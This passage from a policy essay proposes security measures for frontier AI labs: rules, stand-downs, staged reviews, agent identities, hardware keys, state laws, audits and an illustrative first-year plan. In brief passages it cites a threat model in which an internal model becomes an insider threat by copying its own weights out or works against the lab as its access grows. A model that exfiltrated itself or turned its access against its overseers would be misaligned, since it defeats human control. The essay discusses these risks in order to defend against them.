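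"Security first" is harder to apply in a lab than at Microsoft, because safety is often on both sides of the conflict. A researcher who wants a copy of the weights to find out why a model deceives its users isn't chasing a feature. The rule should therefore settle the conflicts that come up most often, for example:

- Nobody starts training a new frontier model until the head of security has approved where the lab will keep the weights.
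- Nobody copies frontier weights to a laptop, whatever the deadline.
- An agent gets access for one task and loses it when the task ends.
- If the heads of research and security disagree, the chief executive decides within two days and records the reason.

The last line matters most because, without a time limit, the side that benefits from delay can get its way by waiting. A record is also needed so that people can later count how often security was overruled.

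The lab should also write down which attackers it means to stop, because staff can't otherwise judge whether a shortcut is acceptable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some developers have committed to protecting weights from criminal groups and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments.

### What a stand-down would cost

A lab that can't afford to fall behind its rivals could stop only some teams, or reserve part of everyone's week for security. The figures below are an illustration for an invented lab of 2,000 people, 1,200 of them researchers and engineers:

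| Option | Who takes part | Length | Person-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | All 1,200 | 4 weeks | 4,800 |
| Partial stop | The 15 to 25 people who know weight storage and logins best | 48 weeks | About 1,000 |
| Reserved share | All 1,200, for half a day a week | 48 weeks | 5,760 |

The reserved share takes the most staff time, although it seems to take the least because it delays no single release. It is also the easiest measure to drop before a launch, so the lab would have to track how many of the reserved hours each team used.

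Stopping all normal work for four weeks is harder to evade, but most of the 1,200 people could do little security work in that time. In 2002 nearly every Windows developer had written code that strangers could attack, whereas a lab's weights pass through far fewer systems. A researcher who prepares training data, for example, would probably spend the four weeks on courses.

The partial stop focuses the time on the areas of risk, but the same people often prepare the next training run, so their absence may affect the whole lab. The lab can reduce the disruption by letting current runs continue, since those need people to watch them but few new features.

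A partial stop is probably best for most labs, with time reserved only for researchers who have to change how they work. A full stop makes sense after a confirmed intrusion, when the lab doesn't know which of its systems it can trust.

### Reviewing a model before it exists

Microsoft could leave its Final Security Review until just before release because an unreleased product couldn't hurt customers. Model weights are worth stealing long before release. During training, a lab regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model that let training resume after a crash. By release, the lab may have months of checkpoints stored in several places, and staff and agents may have been using the model for weeks.

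*Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that labs' security doesn't match the capabilities of the models they use internally. It adds that poor security could let such a model become an insider threat, for instance by copying itself out of the company.

Under some plans, developers would tighten security even later than a release review. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that would strengthen the protection of its weights "if and when we observe evidence" that its models are proficient at certain threats. But tests can find a dangerous ability only after the weights exist, and anyone who copied the weights before the protection improved would still have them.

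The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft to which security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, aims to let labs switch to the highest level of protection within six months of deciding to. That is ambitious, because some of the buildings and chips take years to prepare. But the gap between recent models can be as little as two months, so a lab has to choose the level of protection before training, based on a forecast of what the model will be able to do.

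The release review would become a series of reviews:

1. Before training, reviewers check where the checkpoints will go, who can open them, how fast data can leave and whether the logs work.
2. During training, they compare test results with the forecast and can pause the run if the model is more capable than expected.
3. Before internal use, they decide which company systems the model may reach and who will watch it.
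4. Before release, they consider what customers and attackers could do with it.

A lab can keep the useful parts of Microsoft's process, including an adviser from outside the team, the power to refuse, and a signed report when executives accept a risk. Because stolen model weights could hurt outsiders as well as customers, the lab's directors should see every signed report.

### Checks that work whoever wrote the code

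Microsoft trained 8,500 people in 2002 because people wrote all its code. At a lab where AI writes nine-tenths of the code, a course for engineers affects the requests they make, the changes they approve, and the tenth they write themselves. The lab can give its coding agents security instructions but can't be sure the agents will follow them, so the system that builds and deploys software has to block unsafe code.

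Exchange Online lacked a check that would have rejected tokens signed with the wrong kind of key. To catch the same mistake, a lab could have its build system send such a token to every new service and block the deployment of any service that accepts it. Someone other than the service's author, or at least a different model, should write this test, because an author who forgot the check will probably forget the test too.

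Human reviewers should concentrate on the small part of the code where a mistake could expose the weights, such as storage, logins, limits on outbound data and build rules. Google's review guidance covers changes to access and configuration as well as code. A lab needs the same coverage, because an agent could open a storage area to the internet by editing one setting.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* is much stricter. It requires the weights to be kept in isolated enclaves where only tested and signed code can run, and it bans interactive coding there. This would hamper researchers who study a model's inner workings, because they often make a small change, look at the result and try again. A lab could let them work freely on older or smaller models and apply the tested-code rule only to the newest ones. The draft's full effect on research is unknown.

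### Identities for agents and training jobs

A training job may run unattended for weeks on thousands of chips. If it runs under the login of the person who started it, it can reach everything that person can, and the logs won't show whether the person or the job opened a file.

Each job should instead have its own short-lived identity, which records who started it, which version of the code it runs, which files it needs and when it ends. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to repair a failing test:

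1. The agent gets an identity that lasts two hours and covers only the test and the program it checks.
2. It can send questions to the lab's model but can't open the files that hold the weights.
3. It needs another team's logs, so it sends a request with a reason, and a member of that team decides.
4. After two hours the identity expires, and the agent starts its next task without any of this access.

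The expiry matters because access tends to accumulate. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a lab that occasionally gives its model access to fairly sensitive resources, and warns that this access can grow over the model's working life. The lab has hardware keys, device checks and limits on how fast data can leave staff computers, but it didn't design them to stop sophisticated insiders, which would include a highly capable model working against the lab.

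Many security specialists share this concern. For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked what the field should do, and rules for what agents may access came third in importance. Several authors disclose that they work for companies that sell security testing or agent monitoring, so they have an interest in the result.

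Separate identities won't stop every theft, because two permitted actions can combine to produce a forbidden result. One job might be allowed to copy weights to a shared folder, and another to send that folder to a supplier. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes a similar problem inside AI chips, which currently have no mechanism to prevent it. A physical limit on outbound data is a good second defence because it works even when the access rules are wrong.

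People should also have less direct access to model weights. In a chapter on limiting privileges, Google describes its goal of having engineers change production systems through automated tools instead of accessing them directly. If a lab did the same for weights, a researcher could submit an experiment and receive the results without being able to copy the model.

In its documentation on production services, Google accepts that removing everyone's access may not be viable, because engineers have to keep the services running. It instead requires them to give a reason and get another person's approval. A lab would need the same arrangement for jobs such as rescuing a crashed training run.

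### Hardware keys and pay

Hardware keys work in a lab for the same reason they worked at Google. Two basic keys for each of 2,000 staff would cost about $80,000 at 2018 prices. A lab that hasn't issued keys to all its staff should do so in the first month.

Attackers will then look for ways around the keys, such as a help desk that resets a login for a convincing caller or a supplier's system that still accepts passwords. Labs should put their purchased HR, sales and IT software behind the same login, because Cathedral reached Anthropic's business systems through such software. Agents can't tap a key, but labs must avoid giving them permanent accounts that skip the requirement.

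Microsoft's pay rules are the least promising measure to copy. Very little of Nadella's pay depended on security, and a lab's staff may own shares whose value can double in a year, so they would hardly notice a bonus for security.

Research teams care about computing time, which labs never have enough of. The lab could hold back chips for a team's next experiment while the team has a serious repair overdue. Like the SDL's power to block a release, this would take effect at once. The lab should base this penalty only on overdue repairs, never on the number of problems a team reports, or teams will stop reporting them.

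Engineers should be responsible for the agents they start, including any access they approve for them, because otherwise nobody will be responsible for most of the lab's work. Performance reviews could be useful for holding engineers to this.

### What the state laws require

No US body can currently investigate a lab the way the Cyber Safety Review Board investigated Microsoft. When the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the Board's members in January 2025, it also dismissed its AI Safety and Security Board, according to *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (Axios, 2025). Senators asked the department to bring back the review board in a letter that Senator Warner's office (2025) published that May. In September, *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (Greene, 2025) still described the review board's future as undecided, and the department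 doesn't appear to have revived it since.

Three states have passed laws on frontier AI that cover some of the same ground. They apply mainly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations:

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
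| Security of unreleased weights | Publish the lab's practices and follow them | The same, but "in detail" | The same as California |
| Time to report a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |

None of the three sets a minimum level of security. A lab has to publish how it protects unreleased weights and then follow what it published, so a lab with modest practices can comply by describing them accurately. The security duty covers only weights, not the training methods that a thief might value nearly as much.

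The reporting rules don't cover every theft of model weights. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), unauthorised access to weights is a critical incident only if it results in death or injury, and the other two states use the same test. If a foreign government copied a lab's best model, these provisions would not require the lab to tell the state until someone got hurt or the theft led to a catastrophe. By then it might be impossible to trace the harm to the stolen copy.

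The public will learn little from the reports that labs do file. California keeps them confidential and will publish only anonymous yearly totals. New York is similar, although the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office in the state's financial regulator to receive reports and charges the labs for the office's costs. The fines are small for companies of this size, reaching $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York.

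California's protection for employees may do more for security. Large developers must give staff who handle catastrophic risks an anonymous way to report serious dangers or breaches of the law. They must update anyone who files a report every month and show the reports to directors every quarter. A lab that breaks its published framework also breaks the law, so a security engineer who sees it ignoring its own rules on model weights can also go to the state's attorney general. The lab may not retaliate. A rule like this might have brought Andrew Harris's warnings about Microsoft's login software to the company's directors years earlier.

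California also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a lab follows its framework, unless the lab made them reasonably and in good faith. But the law doesn't explicitly require a lab to correct an honest statement that later proves wrong, as happened with Microsoft's account of the stolen key.

### Whether audits can replace an investigation

Illinois's law is the only one in the US that requires a third-party audit, according to DLA Piper (2026). New York's law nearly included an audit requirement too, but negotiators removed it after heavy influence from industry, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

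Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the lab may have a financial interest in the other, and the lab can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the lab may require the auditor to read them on site and take no copies. The lab must publish a summary and a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

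The auditor checks whether the lab met the law's requirements, which mostly means whether it followed its own framework. A lab that wants an easy audit therefore has a reason to write a vague one. For example, if Microsoft had published a promise to replace its signing keys automatically, an auditor in 2022 would have found the promise broken, but Microsoft might well have passed if it had promised only to "manage keys securely".

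*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends a tougher approach, in which auditors independently verify a company's claims and compare its practices with the best in the industry. Other governments could still choose this approach. Virginia is studying a system of independent verifiers, and a draft federal bill would license them.

Even a demanding audit wouldn't replace the Board, because auditors look once a year at how a company is meant to work, whereas the Board spent months finding out how one intrusion had happened. But the Board could start only after the damage was done, and an auditor might have noticed in time that there was no alert for old keys. The country needs both kinds of review, and AI labs are currently subject to neither.

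Without waiting for Congress, a lab could sign an agreement now with outside investigators who would start within days of a serious intrusion and have access to staff and logs. The investigators should have no ties to competitors, and the lab should be able to remove secrets from their report but not change the conclusions. The one serious gap would be that private investigators, like the labs, lack the classified intelligence that might identify a state attacker.

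Labs could also tell each other about intrusions sooner. Gekker and colleagues ranked incident sharing second for importance and sixth for value for money.

### Signs that a measure is failing

Most of these measures can look healthy in a quarterly report after they have stopped working:

| Measure | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Written rule | Leaders have never used it to delay anything |
| Partial stop | The team's members are back on product work before they finish the repairs |
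| Review before training | Runs start first and approvals follow |
| Build checks | People approve sensitive changes within seconds, or switch off tests that fail |
| Identities for agents | Jobs run under people's names, or keep access after they finish |
| Hardware keys | The help desk resets more and more logins |
| Computing time tied to repairs | Teams report fewer problems, but outside testers find as many as before |
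| Audit | The lab rewrites its framework to match what it already does |

### A first year at an invented lab

Suppose 600 of the invented lab's 2,000 people can open, and therefore copy, the files that hold its frontier weights. The lab wants to cut that number sharply without stopping research. All figures here are made up to illustrate the order and rough scale of the work.

The first quarter is for inventory and logging. Fifteen people stop their other work and form a core team. Peck and colleagues advise recruiting leaders from each important area, such as identity, networks and business applications, and having them commit their experts' time. A lab should add a senior researcher who knows which experiments the changes could break.

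The team lists every copy of the weights, including checkpoints and copies on researchers' own machines, and every person, job and agent that can open them. It immediately deletes stray copies and limits outbound data. The new access system only records the requests it would have refused, much as Google's simulator did before the move to BeyondCorp.

By the end of March, the logs show that 270 of the 600 people never opened the weights. Another 210 opened them only for routine work that a shared service could do for them, such as testing a model. The other 120 needed direct access.

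In the **second quarter**, the lab removes access from the 270 people who never used it. It sets up emergency access first, because a three-month log misses people who need the weights only when something breaks. A staff member gives a reason, a colleague on call approves the request within minutes, and the access ends after four hours. The security team reviews each case the next day. The lab practises this process before removing anyone's access, because if it doesn't work quickly, people will keep private copies of the weights in case they need them.

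In the third quarter, the lab requires its 210 routine users to move to the shared service. The service doesn't yet work for 40 of them, so the lab gives each an exception with an owner and an end date no more than 90 days away. Only an executive outside the user's department can renew an exception.

In the fourth quarter, better tools replace direct access for 50 of the 120 people who needed it, and the lab closes 25 exceptions. It also hires outside testers to try to steal a decoy file as large as the real weights.

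| Illustrative figures | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who can open weights at the end | 600 | 330 | 160 | 85 |
| Jobs and agents with permanent access | 900 | 700 | 250 | 40 |
| Open exceptions | 0 | 0 | 40 | 15 |
| Refused requests | 0 | 300 | 1,200 | 500 |
| Refusals that blocked legitimate work | 0 | 60 | 420 | 75 |
| Staff time in person-weeks | 240 | 370 | 470 | 335 |
| Share of all staff time | 1.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 1.4% |

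The third quarter takes the most staff time. The core team, now 25 people, works 12 weeks each, or 300 person-weeks in total. The 210 routine users each take three days to change how they work, which adds 126 person-weeks. If each of the 420 mistaken refusals takes up four hours of someone's time, that adds 42 more, for a total of 468.

Over the year the programme takes about 1.5 per cent of the lab's time, but the lost time is spread unevenly, and a researcher could lose two days just before a deadline. In the third quarter 35 per cent of refusals block legitimate work, and leaders will face demands to pause the programme. They should warn staff about this beforehand and publish the percentage every week. If it hasn't fallen by the fourth quarter, the lab should correct its rules before cutting more access.

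Refusals are less disruptive when people can see what went wrong. Google's *How BeyondCorp can help businesses be more productive* describes a browser extension that shows employees the state of their connection, so that they and support staff can find faults quickly. A lab's system could similarly show a researcher which rule blocked an experiment and who can approve it.

There is little published evidence on lost research time. Google reported that BeyondCorp caused few support requests, but support requests don't measure delayed experiments, and Google's staff could easily get exceptions. The lab should therefore collect its own evidence, for example by comparing how long a typical experiment takes before and after each cut.

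A fall in refusals can also mean that researchers have found a way round the system. The lab can check by scanning its computers every month for files large enough to be weights, and by asking people privately which workarounds they use. If a workaround is common, the official route is probably too slow, and speeding it up will help more than punishing people.

The outside testers start from an ordinary researcher's account and, separately, from an agent's. They record how much of the decoy they copy out and how long it takes anyone to notice. If they copy out all of it, cutting access from 600 people to 85 has not protected the weights. The lab should then fix the route they used and repeat the test before reporting any progress to its directors.

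The lab should also keep the core team together into the second year. The 15 exceptions still open will be the most awkward, and Google's managers lost interest at this stage.
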